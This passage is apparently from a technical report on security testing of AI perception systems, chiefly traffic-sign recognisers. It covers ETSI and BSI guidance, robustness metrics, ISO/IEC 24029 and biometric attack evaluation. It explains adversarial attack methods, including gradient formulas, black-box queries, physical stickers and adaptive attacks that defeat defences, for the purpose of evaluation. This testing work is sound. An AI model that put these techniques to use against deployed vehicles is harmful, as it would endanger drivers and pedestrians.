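In 2025 the BSI turned to criteria for particular sectors. *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*, from the security consultancy usd AG, describes one catalogue for public administration and one for finance. The first covers AI systems from development to decommissioning and gives guidance on risk analysis, documentation and regular reviews. The second turns the AI Act's requirements into a testing framework for banks and other financial companies, and links questions about procedures with technical tests, including robustness tests.

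According to the consultancy iason, the finance catalogue has ten areas, one of which covers security and robustness. Companies can assess themselves or bring in an outside auditor. The assessment begins with a questionnaire about the system and its risks, and the answers determine how the rest proceeds. Adding technical tests could correct AIC4's main weakness, provided that similar systems are tested with the same attacks and thresholds. If each bank can still choose its own, customers and regulators will have the same difficulty comparing results as the map publisher.

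## What the ETSI reports supply for security testing

AIC4 lets a provider choose how to attack its own model. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has published reports that describe many possible attacks, how to tell whether a test has failed, and when to stop testing. Since December 2025, it has also had a European standard that requires developers to test their AI systems.

### From industry group to technical committee

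ETSI launched an industry group called Securing Artificial Intelligence in October 2019. ETSI (2019) stated that there was no common understanding of what counts as an attack on AI, so the group's first tasks included defining the threats. According to Electronic Specifier's *Report paves the way for first world standards in securing AI*, the group's first publication described the problem in general terms.

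The European Commission can ask standards organisations to write standards that support EU laws, but ETSI's rules exclude industry groups from this work. ETSI therefore turned its Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI) industry group into a technical committee, which took over the group's projects and first met in December 2023 (ETSI, 2023). The committee also reissued older reports under new numbers. The first report, GR SAI 004, became TR 104 221, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (ETSI, 2025).

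The new status did not bring the committee all the work it may have wanted. Its chair, Cadzow (2025), noted in *A view from ETSI TC SAI* that ETSI had not been invited to address the Commission's request for standards under the AI Act.

ETSI's technical reports (TR) are only informative, while its technical specifications (TS) and European standards (EN) can set requirements, which they express with "shall".

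| Document | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| TR 104 066 (July 2024) | Informative | Security tests for machine-learning components |
| TR 104 222 (July 2024) | Informative | Survey of defences |
| TR 104 221 (January 2025) | Informative | Description of the problem |
| TR 103 910 (February 2025) | Informative | Test methods for machine-learning systems |
| EN 304 223 (December 2025) | Normative | Baseline security requirements |
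| TS 104 216 (in development in January 2026) | Specification | Assessing conformity with EN 304 223 |

### Fuzzing, metamorphic tests and differential tests

TR 104 066, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), is the most useful of these documents for a laboratory. It covers only the machine-learning component, which for the traffic-sign recogniser means the network without the camera or the sign memory. Three of its methods come from ordinary software testing.

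Fuzzing is a form of mutation testing, in which the tester makes new inputs by altering existing ones. A fuzzer for ordinary software changes inputs at random and keeps those that make the program run code it hasn't run before. Odena and Goodfellow adapted this to neural networks. Their tool adds random noise to a picture and treats the result as new if it is far enough from its nearest neighbour. They used it to find numerical errors, where the network returns "not a number" instead of an answer. Fuzzing could reveal that the recogniser fails on certain pictures, but it is a poor way to design a sticker because random changes seldom fool a network.

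Metamorphic testing checks how a program's output changes when its input changes. Someone who doesn't know the sine of 1 can still check that a calculator gives the same sine for 1 and 1 + 2π. A rule about how the outputs for different inputs are related is called a metamorphic relation.

To apply this, an evaluator could take a photograph that the recogniser classifies as "speed limit 30" and add a grey strip along the edge of the sign, clear of the digits. The expected output is still "speed limit 30", so the test fails if the recogniser outputs "speed limit 80". Another relation requires the output to change. If the recogniser classifies a photograph as "turn right ahead", it should classify the mirror image as "turn left ahead".

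Choosing the wrong relation produces false alarms. TR 103 910, ETSI's *AI Testing; Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025), suggests that flipping a handwritten digit horizontally or vertically should not change the answer. But a mirrored 2 is not a proper 2, and a 6 flipped both ways looks like a 9. A metamorphic test can also miss errors. If the recogniser reads the sign as "speed limit 50" both with and without the strip, it passes the test even though both answers are wrong.

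Differential testing gives the same input to two systems that should agree. Suppose the supplier trains the network on a workstation and then compresses it to fit the camera's chip. The evaluator shows both versions the same 10,000 unlabelled photographs. The two versions disagree on 12, including a 30 sign at dusk that the workstation version reads as "30" and the camera version as "80". Someone then has to check only those 12 photographs to find out which version is wrong.

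This test works well for faults introduced by the compression, but it is much weaker against stickers because both versions may make the same mistake. ETSI notes that adversarial examples can fool networks with different designs and training data, so even an independently trained reference network might also classify a manipulated sign as "80".

### Attacks with full knowledge

TR 104 066 compares 20 techniques for making adversarial examples. Twelve require full knowledge of the network. The other eight require none, although most of those eight require the attacker to query the network. ETSI has no category for an attacker with partial knowledge, such as someone who knows the type of network but not its weights.

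The fast gradient sign method is one of the simplest:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label and x′ is the altered picture. J is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is, and ∇ₓJ is how the loss changes with each pixel value. The attacker changes every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. With ε = 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a value of 120 becomes 128 if brightening that pixel increases the loss, and 112 if darkening it does. To get a particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit 80", the attacker calculates the loss for that label and changes every value in the direction that decreases it.

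Projected gradient descent repeats this in small steps and keeps the total change within the limit. It usually finds better adversarial examples but needs careful tuning. Croce and Hein developed a version that adjusts its own step size, so an evaluator is less likely to mistake the failure of a badly tuned attack for evidence that the network is robust.

The Carlini/Wagner attack looks for a small alteration but has no upper limit on its size. ETSI says the attack therefore always succeeds. A laboratory that used this attack would have to report how large the alteration was.

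The size of a change also depends on how the laboratory measures it. ETSI describes three common measures: the number of values that change, the ordinary geometric distance between the two pictures, and the largest change to any one value. A strip of white paper over a black digit changes few pixels but changes them a lot. It would far exceed a limit of 8 per pixel value, so a recogniser could pass every test within that limit and still fail when the strip is present.

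### Attacks without knowledge of the network

An attacker who can't see inside the network can train a substitute and attack that, or estimate the gradient from the network's outputs. The ZOO attack estimates the gradient by querying the network with one colour value slightly raised, then slightly lowered, and comparing the two outputs. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a complete estimate of a single gradient would take 301,056 queries, or about three and a half days at one query per second. ZOO saves queries by working on a random selection of values and a simplified version of the picture.

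ZOO works by measuring small changes in the network's confidence, so it can't be used when a camera reports only the name of the sign. The boundary attack needs only the name. It starts with an alteration large enough to cause an error, then reduces it step by step while checking that the answer stays wrong.

The simplest technique is to rotate the picture and shift it sideways or up and down. Testing every combination of 31 angles, 5 horizontal positions and 5 vertical positions takes only 775 pictures. The test is also realistic for a traffic sign, which might be crooked after a lorry has hit the post.

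ETSI's comparison of techniques rates each one's efficiency and the quality of its results as low, medium or high. Some of these ratings contradict the descriptions in the text. The square attack, which alters square patches of the picture, has "low" query efficiency in the comparison but "high" in the text. The comparison also rates ZOO above GenAttack for query efficiency, although the text says GenAttack needs fewer queries. Evaluators should therefore check the original research before using these ratings to choose an attack.

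ETSI also suggests building a database of adversarial examples, since some of them work on several models. A laboratory could then try its collection of stickers on every new recogniser with little effort. However, very few of the transferred stickers that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars worked, so passing this test would be weak evidence of robustness. ETSI adds that testers must make sure the product doesn't recognise the test examples and change its behaviour.

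### How a tester knows that an answer is wrong

A test oracle is a way to decide whether an output is correct. This is difficult for many AI systems because nobody knows all the right answers in advance. Metamorphic relations can serve as an oracle, and so can a reference system in a differential test. ETSI calls them pseudo-oracles because they reveal inconsistencies without establishing the right answer.

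A sticker test on a road sign has a much better oracle, because the evaluator put up the sign and knows what it says. The correct answer becomes unclear again when the alteration is so strong that people can't read the sign either. The laboratory could show the altered signs to a few drivers and exclude any signs they misread.

When a product gives different answers in repeated tests, a statistical oracle can estimate how likely the verdict is to be right. Suppose the recogniser misreads a clean sign on 2 of 100 approaches and the same sign with a sticker on 12 of 100. If the sticker had no effect, 12 or more of the 14 errors would occur with the sticker in only about 1 in 200 such experiments, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the sticker makes a difference.

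### How much testing is enough

Testers of ordinary software often measure what share of the code their tests run. The equivalent for neural networks is neuron coverage, the share of the network's calculating units that the test images activate above a chosen threshold.

Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons. One picture activates 300 of them and a second activates 250, including 100 of the same ones. Together they activate 450 neurons, or 45%. ETSI's formula, however, counts only neurons that every picture activates, which gives 10%. This must be a mistake, because adding more pictures could then never raise the coverage.

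A finer measure divides the range of values each neuron produced during training into equal sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. If a neuron ranged from 0 to 10 and there are five sections, test values of 1, 3 and 3.5 reach two of them, or 40%. Other measures count values outside the training range, or calculate how far a test picture's neuron values are from the patterns seen in training. These could help an evaluator notice that the tests contain nothing like a snow-covered sign.

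High coverage is weak evidence of security. ETSI advises against relying on coverage alone, citing research by Dong and colleagues that found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness. In TR 103 910, ETSI adds that this research did not examine some of the more complex coverage measures.

TR 104 066 suggests ending testing when a robustness target is reached instead. For example, testing could end once the evaluator has shown that no alteration below a certain size changes the network's answer. But ETSI leaves the size to whoever sets the requirement and warns that some calculations may be infeasible for large networks.

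### Testing the whole system

TR 103 910 comes from a different ETSI committee, which specialises in test methods. It covers the data, the training process, the finished system and its operation, as well as the network. For the recogniser, this could mean checking the training labels first, then the network, then the network with the camera and sign memory, and finally the car on a real road.

The report also describes combinatorial testing, which covers combinations of conditions without trying them all. Suppose an evaluator wants to test four kinds of weather, four distances, three light levels, three amounts of dirt and three stickers, which makes 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 432 combinations. The minimum number of tests that includes every pair of conditions at least once is 16, because each kind of weather must occur with each distance.

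The error rate depends on how often each condition appears in the tests. If a quarter of these tests take place in snow and the recogniser fails half of those and no others, its error rate is 12.5%. If snow falls during only 2% of actual driving, weighting the results to match gives a rate of 1%. ETSI recommends this kind of weighting, which makes sense for estimating ordinary reliability. But an attacker can choose the sign, the sticker and often the day, so a security evaluator should also report the result for the worst combination.

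In the dispute over whether to attack the model or the assets around it, ETSI supports doing both. It says security depends on the model's behaviour, conventional information security and safeguards against exploitation, such as checks on incoming data. An evaluator following this approach would test the system against stickers meant to fool the model as well as forged updates.

ETSI also acknowledges that it is still unclear how to show that tests of a machine-learning system are complete. The report therefore doesn't establish what would count as a "methodical" search of a neural network at AVA_VAN levels 4 and 5.

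### What ETSI says about defences

TR 104 222 is the reissued mitigation report. KIOS's *certification and evaluation*, an overview of AI standards, describes it as a technical survey of ways to protect AI systems against known or potential threats. The survey also covers the challenges and limits of these defences in certain uses. An evaluator could use it to work out which defences a supplier might have chosen and where to look for weaknesses.

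The testing reports give examples of such weaknesses. Carlini and Wagner developed their attack to show that defensive distillation, a method of hardening neural networks, was ineffective. TR 103 910 recommends training networks on adversarial examples, detecting suspicious inputs and limiting the number of queries. It also suggests obscuring the output so that attackers can't infer the gradient. This would hinder ZOO but not necessarily the boundary attack, which doesn't need a gradient. A supplier that relies on obscuring the output should therefore expect the evaluator to try both attacks.

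### The baseline requirements in EN 304 223

EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), began in April 2025 as a technical specification, which Cadzow traces to a UK-led consultation on a code of practice. ETSI adopted the European standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it.

The standard has 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models. It assigns duties to developers, who create or adapt an AI system, and system operators, who deploy it. For the recogniser, the developer would roughly be the supplier, and the system operator would be the carmaker.

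| Provision | Force |
|---|---|
| Developers and operators design the system to withstand adversarial attacks | Required |
| Developers test everything they release as part of a security assessment | Required |
| Operators test the system before deployment, with the developer's support | Required |
| Both re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use | Required |
| Both use independent security testers with relevant skills | Recommended |
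| Developers share their test findings with operators | Recommended |
| Developers check whether outputs let users reverse engineer the model | Recommended |
| Developers repeat security testing after a major update | Recommended |

A supplier could satisfy the duty to test by having its own staff try a single weak attack. ETSI doesn't say how strong an attacker the system must withstand, so the duty to withstand attacks may be less strict than it sounds. If a developer can't resolve a threat, it must tell the operator, who must inform the users. This would at least prevent a supplier from concealing a sticker that it knows can fool the system.

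ETSI refers readers to TS 104 216 for guidance on assessing conformity with the standard. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, that specification was still in development in January 2026. Its usefulness for security testing depends largely on whether its guidance is to look for records of a test or to judge how good the test was.

Another specification, TS 104 008, deals with AI systems that change frequently. ETSI (2026) describes it as a method for automatically and continuously assessing whether a system still meets its requirements. The method could suit a recogniser that gets a new network every few months, because a computer can repeat the digital tests on each version, although people would still have to run the tests with printed stickers on a road.

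### What an evaluator still has to supply

Neither TR 104 066 nor EN 304 223 contains an attack rating, a pass threshold or a protocol for physical tests. TR 104 066's comparison of techniques comes closest to a rating because it covers the attacker's knowledge and computing effort. But the label "low" efficiency could mean an hour or a month, and the comparison leaves out the expertise and equipment an attacker needs. An evaluator would have to estimate these separately to calculate the attack potential.

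TR 103 910 goes further on thresholds by giving guidance on matching acceptance criteria to what is being tested. However, the report is informative, so two suppliers don't have to use the same criteria.

The lack of a protocol for physical tests is the most serious gap for traffic signs. TR 104 066 can help an evaluator design a sticker's pattern, but not decide how to print the sticker, where to put it, or how fast and in what light to drive past it. Two laboratories testing the same attack could therefore get different results, for example because one printed the sticker on glossy paper.

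ETSI has announced a report that will apply EN 304 223 to generative AI, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary. A similar document for perception systems could set standard sticker sizes, distances and lighting conditions, and require laboratories to publish how many approaches failed for each.

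## What quantitative robustness metrics prove

ETSI suggests that a laboratory could stop testing once a product reaches a robustness target. Several metrics could express such a target, but they prove different things. Attacking a set of test pictures gives only an upper bound on a network's robustness, while a mathematical proof gives only a lower bound, which is usually far below the upper one.

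### Four metrics

In the definitions below, f is the network, x is a picture and y is its correct label. The attacker adds an alteration r, and ‖r‖ is its size, for example the largest change to any one colour value. The test permits alterations up to size ε.

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Minimal adversarial distance | Δ(x) = the smallest ‖r‖ for which f(x + r) ≠ y |
| Robust accuracy | R(ε) = the share of test pictures with Δ(x) > ε |
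| Attack success rate | ASR(ε) = the share of test pictures for which a given attack finds an error with ‖r‖ ≤ ε |
| Certified accuracy | C(ε) = the share of test pictures for which a proof shows that Δ(x) > ε |

A picture that the network misreads without any alteration has a distance of 0, so R(0) is the ordinary accuracy.

Nobody can try every possible alteration, so the true robust accuracy of a large network is almost always unknown. The "robust accuracy" reported in most publications is 1 − ASR(ε), the share of images on which one specific attack failed. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) uses the term in this sense.

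Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, prefer to report adversarial distance because robust accuracy records only a pass or fail for each picture. If one network withstands every change of up to 7 but none of 8, and another fails at the slightest change, both have a robust accuracy of 0% at a limit of 8.

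Suppose network A has a robust accuracy of 80% at a perturbation limit of 2 and 20% at a limit of 8, while network B has 65% and 40%. A supplier who can choose which limit to report can make either network look better. A curve that shows robust accuracy at every limit solves this problem.

### Upper and lower bounds

If the attack and the proof concern the same network, pictures and limit, the metrics always have this order:

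C(ε) ≤ R(ε) ≤ 1 − ASR(ε)

An altered picture that fools the network proves that the smallest alteration able to fool it is no larger than the one found. If the attack fails, the picture may still be vulnerable to a better attack. A successful robustness proof rules out every attack within the limit, but if the proof fails, the picture may still be safe.

In the following illustration, with invented figures, a laboratory tests a sign recogniser on 1,000 photographs.

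| Result | Photographs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The attack found an error | 380 | Not robust |
| The attack failed, but there is no proof | 210 | Unknown |
| A proof rules out any error within the limit | 410 | Robust |

The attack failed on 620 photographs, so the true robust accuracy on this set is between 41% and 62%. A supplier who advertises "62% robust accuracy" is quoting the highest figure the evidence allows.

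The carmaker wants to know about signs in general, so there is also a sampling error. If the photographs are a random sample, the standard error of a share p is √(p(1 − p)/n). With n = 1,000, this is about 1.5 percentage points for both p = 0.41 and p = 0.62, so the usual 95% margin is about 3 points. The range therefore widens to between 38% and 65%.

A carmaker that requires 70% can reject this network, and one that requires 35% can accept it. If the requirement is 50%, the test is inconclusive. Testing 100,000 photographs would reduce the margin of error to 0.3 points, but the 21-point gap would remain until someone found a better attack or a tighter proof. The margin of error would be too small if many of the photographs showed the same few signs.

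Some published robustness figures are only estimates, though they look like lower bounds. The popular CLEVER metric, for example, samples points around an image and estimates the distance to the nearest error. Siedel and colleagues note that it gives no guarantee, and its results fell short of their expectations.

### When a proof is feasible

The BSI's *Security of AI-Systems* (2022) helps developers choose a method for proving or estimating robustness. Experts from the research institutes Fraunhofer AISEC and Fraunhofer IAIS, the laboratory TÜViT and the BSI wrote its guidelines. They use "verification" for methods that find exact bounds and "certification" for methods that approximate or estimate them. Neither term refers to a certificate from a certification body.

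| Size of the network | Method | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 neurons and 6 layers | Complete verification | Whether an error exists within the limit |
| Up to 100,000 neurons and 10 layers | Linear relaxation | A guarantee for some pictures, no answer for others |
| Any size | Randomised smoothing | A probable guarantee for a modified network |
| Any size | Scores from attacks | No guarantee |

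Linear relaxation replaces the network's exact behaviour with bounds that are easier to calculate, but these can be too loose to prove that a safe image is safe. Suppose two neurons both output the brightness of the same pixel, which can vary between 0.4 and 0.6. The network answers "stop" as long as the first neuron's output minus the second's, plus 0.1, is above zero. The two outputs are equal, so the result is always 0.1 and the answer never changes. But a crude method that tracks each neuron separately has to allow for the first being 0.4 while the second is 0.6. This gives 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.1, so the method can't rule out an error. In a deep network, such inaccuracies build up from layer to layer.

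Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the network's most frequent answer, without examining the network's internals. If one answer wins by a wide margin, a small alteration to the picture is very unlikely to change the result. However, the guarantee applies to the network with noise and voting together, so the recogniser in the car would have to use both.

The size limits are from 2022, and even then special training could raise the limit for complete verification to about 100,000 neurons. Because verification takes a lot of computation, the BSI expected most developers to rely on other measures, except in high-risk applications. It also warned that a guarantee covers only the type of alteration examined.

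### The BSI and LatticeFlow study

A year before this guidance, the BSI and LatticeFlow, a Swiss company that tests AI models, published *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021), a study of two traffic-sign recognition networks trained on the GTSRB photographs. The "pre-trained" network had already learned from a large, general set of images and read 99.0% of the unaltered test signs correctly. The smaller "self-trained" network started from scratch and reached 97.4%.

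The researchers altered the 12,630 test photographs with noise, small pixel changes, rotations, shifts, blurring and changes of colour and brightness. They also tried alterations specific to traffic signs, such as adding a sticker of varying size and position. Their robustness score is the share of photographs that the network still classifies correctly under every alteration of a given type within a stated range.

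| Alteration | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, rotation, uniform brightness, hue | At least 93.9% for both networks |
| Large changes to a few pixels | Below two thirds for the self-trained network |
| Small changes to all pixels | About half for the self-trained network, almost zero for the pre-trained one |
| Shift alone; change of size alone; both together | 94.7%; 93.0%; 85.5% |
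| A sticker on the sign | "Very low" |

The more accurate network did worse against small changes to all pixels, so buyers shouldn't take ordinary accuracy as a sign of robustness.

Testing shifts and resizing together reveals errors that separate tests miss. Shifting caused errors on 5.3% of the pictures and resizing on 7.0%. Even if no picture failed both tests, 87.7% would have passed both. Only 85.5% passed the combined test, so if it used the same ranges of shifts and sizes, at least 2.2% of the pictures withstood each change alone but not the two together.

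The high scores partly reflect the training. Both networks were trained on images rotated by up to 15 degrees and on images with mild colour changes, and Berghoff and colleagues found that robustness at least partly matched what the training had covered. The score also excludes images that the network misclassifies without any alteration, so a network with an accuracy of 97.4% and a score of 94% would have a robust accuracy of only about 91.6% under the definition above.

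Berghoff and colleagues concluded that such systematic tests are feasible and show where a model fails, for example in direct sunlight. They called for a standard method with concrete test criteria and compulsory compliance. They expected carmakers' networks to do better than theirs, but expected specialised attacks to lower the scores further, since most of their tests concerned natural changes.

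Later work has partly answered this call. The BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022) was a project to develop requirements, test methods and tools for AI in vehicles. It led to the trial audit by Alagarswamy and colleagues. According to B2B Cyber Security, a follow-up project was to produce concrete test criteria by September 2024 for future vehicle safety tests.

Proofs have also advanced since 2021, when formal methods could not handle modern vision networks and most covered only pixel changes. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* reports guarantees against patches for more than half of its test signs.

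### When the attack is too weak

Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks to find out how much attacks differ in strength. Some of the networks classified small pictures of ten kinds of object, and the others classified ordinary photographs. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per picture.

They rated each attack by comparing its robust accuracy curve with the curve from the best results of all the attacks combined. The rating, called optimality, is

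(B − A) / (B − A*)

where A is the area under the attack's curve and A* is the area under the best combined curve. B is the area if no attack had any effect. For example, if B is 9, A* is 3 and A is 6, the optimality is (9 − 6) / (9 − 3) = 50%.

The same attack can perform very differently in different software libraries. APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, was one of the best attacks. Under one measure of the alteration, its developers' code had an optimality of 90.9%, while the version in the popular Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) reached only about 26%. By default, ART restarted the attack five times instead of once, which used up the permitted passes too soon.

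The developers' own code isn't always the safest choice either. On ordinary photographs, its optimality was 36.2% and 39.1% for two other measures of the alteration, while another library's version reached 95.9% and 97%. The main difference Cinà and colleagues observed was the formula for the loss that the attack tries to increase.

These comparisons used default settings and a fixed budget, so a careful evaluator could get better results from some of the weaker programs, though many users will keep the defaults. Siedel and colleagues also found several attacks in ART unsuitable for measuring distances, partly because some of them make the largest alteration allowed even when a smaller one would be enough.

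The sanity checks that Fernández Llorca and colleagues recommend would catch some faults, such as an attack implementation that succeeded on only 38% of the images even with no limit on how much it could alter them.

No attack averaged 100% optimality, so evaluators should run several and count a picture as a failure if any of them succeeds. Each additional attack can only lower the upper bound or leave it unchanged. The report should also name the library, its version and its settings. Without these details, there is good reason to worry, as Cinà, Pintor and colleagues do in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, that a model "certified" with a poor attack may be easy to fool with a better one.

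### Defences that only hide the gradient

Even a well-written attack can fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness. Suppose a supplier adds a step that rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the calculated gradient is zero and the attack can't use it to choose how to change the image. The measured robust accuracy rises sharply, although the network still makes the same mistakes on the rounded images.

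An adaptive attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient and then check the result on the full system. If the defence rotates or resizes the picture at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random versions.

The BSI describes a series of defences that attacks defeated. In 2017, researchers showed that attackers could evade methods for detecting altered pictures by including the detector in their calculations. In 2018, others showed that defences that hide the gradient are unreliable, and in 2021 a specialised attack again beat detection methods. As a result, researchers broadened the term "white-box" to include knowledge of the defence.

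Adaptive attacks can change the upper bound a great deal but not the lower one. In the example with 1,000 photographs, a better attack might reduce the 620 survivors to 430, but it could not reduce them below 410 unless the proofs or the software that produced them contained a mistake.

Designing an adaptive attack takes skill because someone has to study the defence and think of a way around it. A laboratory can run a public attack suite overnight, but no standard list of attacks can replace this work. An evaluator who reports a high robust accuracy should therefore describe which adaptive attacks the laboratory tried and how long people worked on them.

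### Limits that don't describe the road

A score can also be correct but measure robustness to the wrong changes. The limits on pixel changes that most research uses exclude even a small sticker by a wide margin. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each may change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, the Euclidean distance between the original and the altered picture is at most 8 × √3,072, or about 440. A white sticker that covers a tenth of the picture, on a black background, changes 307 values by 255, which gives a distance of 255 × √307, or about 4,500. A proof that covers every permitted pixel change therefore doesn't apply to the sticker.

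Raising the limit until it includes the sticker would not help, because it would also let the attacker change every pixel so much that nobody could read the sign. The BSI also notes that pixel distances match human vision poorly. Rotating a sign slightly changes many pixel values, but the sign looks the same to a driver.

It makes more sense to test with limits on sticker size, distance and lighting. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) provides artificial pictures of German traffic signs for such tests. The pictures include realistic dirt and wear, and their lighting is physically simulated, so a tester can change one condition at a time. A laboratory could use them to find difficult conditions cheaply and then confirm the results with real signs.

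Even a realistic score for the network may not predict how the car behaves. Suppose a sticker hides a stop sign in 90% of pictures, and the camera has 20 independent chances to detect the sign. A car that remembers detected signs would miss it on 0.9^20, or about 12%, of approaches. A fake sign that fools the network in 10% of pictures would be detected at least once on about 88% of approaches. Successive pictures are similar, so the real figures would be less extreme, but Wang and colleagues calculated that the difference between hiding and faking a sign can exceed 93 percentage points.

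In the road tests, one attack worked every time against a function of a commercial car, although its success rate in the original publication was below 20%. A laboratory that chose its attacks by their published scores might have left it out.

Meyers's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), likewise found that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of how models perform against real attacks. It proposes predicting when a model will fail under attack, so that developers can reject vulnerable designs early. This approach is closer to the idea of attack potential because it considers how long a model withstands attack as well as whether it fails.

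### What ISO/IEC 24029 standardises

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks in three parts.

| Part | Content | What the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2021) | Overview of methods | Which method to use |
| 2 (2023) | Formal methods, which aim at a proof | The inputs to cover and the property to prove |
| 3 (draft of December 2025) | Statistical methods | The test data, alterations, attacks and pass threshold |

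Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) describes three possible outcomes of a formal analysis: a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. A typical property is that the network still classifies a particular photograph as a stop sign when it is rotated by up to 5 degrees. This is a local property, so proving it for one photograph does not prove it for any other. A global property covers all possible inputs but is hard to define for images, because nobody can write down exactly which combinations of pixels show a stop sign.

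The standard also requires that two networks being compared perform the same task, and that the comparison cover the same inputs and prove the same objective. Many comparisons between published robustness scores would not meet these conditions.

The draft of Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) requires users to set a pass threshold in advance and justify it. They must also test meaningful combinations of alterations, which the BSI and LatticeFlow study found important. But the draft gives no thresholds, so results may be as hard to compare as under AIC4.

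The draft's section on measuring adversarial robustness is one short paragraph. It suggests counting errors on inputs altered up to a fixed maximum, and names the fast gradient sign method among the suitable attacks. Cinà and colleagues ranked this method among the five weakest attacks when the change to each pixel value is limited. The paragraph doesn't call for adaptive attacks either. A supplier could follow it and report a high score for a network that a competent attacker would fool easily.

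A buyer who is told that a recogniser "was tested according to ISO/IEC 24029" therefore also needs to know the limit, the attack, the test pictures and the threshold.

### The case for metrics

The strongest argument for metrics is that anyone can recompute them. If a supplier publishes the network, the photographs, the limit and the attack code, a competitor or critic can repeat the test and should again find about 620 survivors, with small differences caused by random starting points. They can also put any of the 380 failures into the network and see the wrong answer. Nobody has to judge whether the attacker was proficient or an expert.

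Fixed tests also make results easy to update. Cinà and colleagues store the smallest alteration that each attack found for each picture, so when somebody submits a new attack, they can update the whole ranking by running only that one. A certification scheme could do the same for sign recognisers and find out within days which networks a new attack affects.

Some evidence suggests that published scores are repeatable. Before testing commercial cars, Wang and colleagues rebuilt three sticker attacks and tried them on the same models and at the same distances that the original researchers used.

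| Attack | Original success rate | Repeated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% |

Two of the three results were almost the same as those reported, and the third attack did better than reported. Yet most attacks had no effect on the commercial cars. Recomputing a score can confirm the calculation without showing that the test represents the product on the road.

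Full openness also conflicts with the secrecy of carmakers' networks and the need to keep test material from suppliers. As a compromise, the laboratory could publish the attack code, the limits and a sample of the pictures, and a second laboratory could repeat the full test under a confidentiality agreement. The supplier could also publish a digital fingerprint of the network, so that carmakers can check whether they received the version that was tested and scored.

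## Biometric sensors: attack ratings and error rates in one evaluation

Laboratories that evaluate face and fingerprint recognition under the Common Criteria use an attack rating and a measured error rate together. This makes biometrics the closest working precedent for evaluating a traffic-sign recogniser. Like a traffic-sign recogniser, a phone's face recognition is a perception component that normally uses a trained neural network, and its attackers use physical objects, such as photographs and masks.

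### Fakes, species and error rates

In a presentation attack, someone presents something to a biometric sensor to interfere with the system. If an attacker holds a photograph of a phone's owner up to the phone, the photograph is the attack instrument. An instrument species is a class of instruments made in the same way from different people's faces or fingers. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure sign-in, publishes its certification rules in *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). Under these rules, gelatin fingerprints made from two different recipes are two species, and so are face photographs printed on two different printer models.

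ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing how well a system detects such attacks. Its main error rates are these:

| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | Share of attacks with one species that the complete system accepts as the owner |
| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | Share of attacks with one species that the fake detector alone takes for a real person |
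| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | Share of genuine presentations that the detector takes for fakes |
| Non-response rates | Share of attacks, or of genuine presentations, that cause no reaction at all |

*ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison* (2022), from the testing laboratory iBeta, gives IAPAR as the measure of successful attacks on a full system. An attack counts as successful only if the fake gets past the detector and also matches the owner.

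The older false accept rate (FAR) is the share of strangers the system accepts when they show their own face or finger. The FIDO Alliance warns that this rate provides no information about dedicated attacks, much as a network's ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to its robust accuracy. The false reject rate (FRR) is the share of genuine users the system rejects.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 excludes vulnerability assessment of the overall system, according to the British Standards Institution. A laboratory can therefore follow it without working out how hard a fake is to make. The ISO/IEC 19989 series fills this gap by applying the Common Criteria to biometric systems. Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2020), on presentation attacks, covers test sizes, maximum error rates, pass criteria and penetration testing with variations of the fakes.

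### A Common Criteria evaluation step by step

A protection-profile module adds requirements to an existing protection profile. The BIO-iTC's *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2026) adds biometric unlocking to the profile for mobile devices. BIO-iTC is a group of certification bodies, laboratories, suppliers and academics. The module covers only device unlocking and leaves payments and online banking to a future profile with higher assurance.

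Version 2.0 came out in March 2025, according to Common Criteria's *Biometrics Security*. The figures below are from the January 2026 draft of version 2.1. The publication of version 2.1 was a topic for a conference talk on 30 September (ICCC's *Biometric Security iTC Status Update*, 2026).

| Level of attack detection | Assumed attacker | Attack potential | Highest permitted IAPAR |
|---|---|---|---|
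| PAD-L1 | Follows published instructions | Basic | 15% |
| PAD-L2 | Has more specialised knowledge and prepares longer | Enhanced-Basic | 7% |
| PAD-L3 | Also prepares for one particular owner | Medium | 7% |

A supplier can also choose no attack detection, so buyers should check the level in the security target. Whatever the level, the FAR must not exceed 0.01% and the FRR 5%. Both limits apply to the upper end of a confidence interval of at least 80%.

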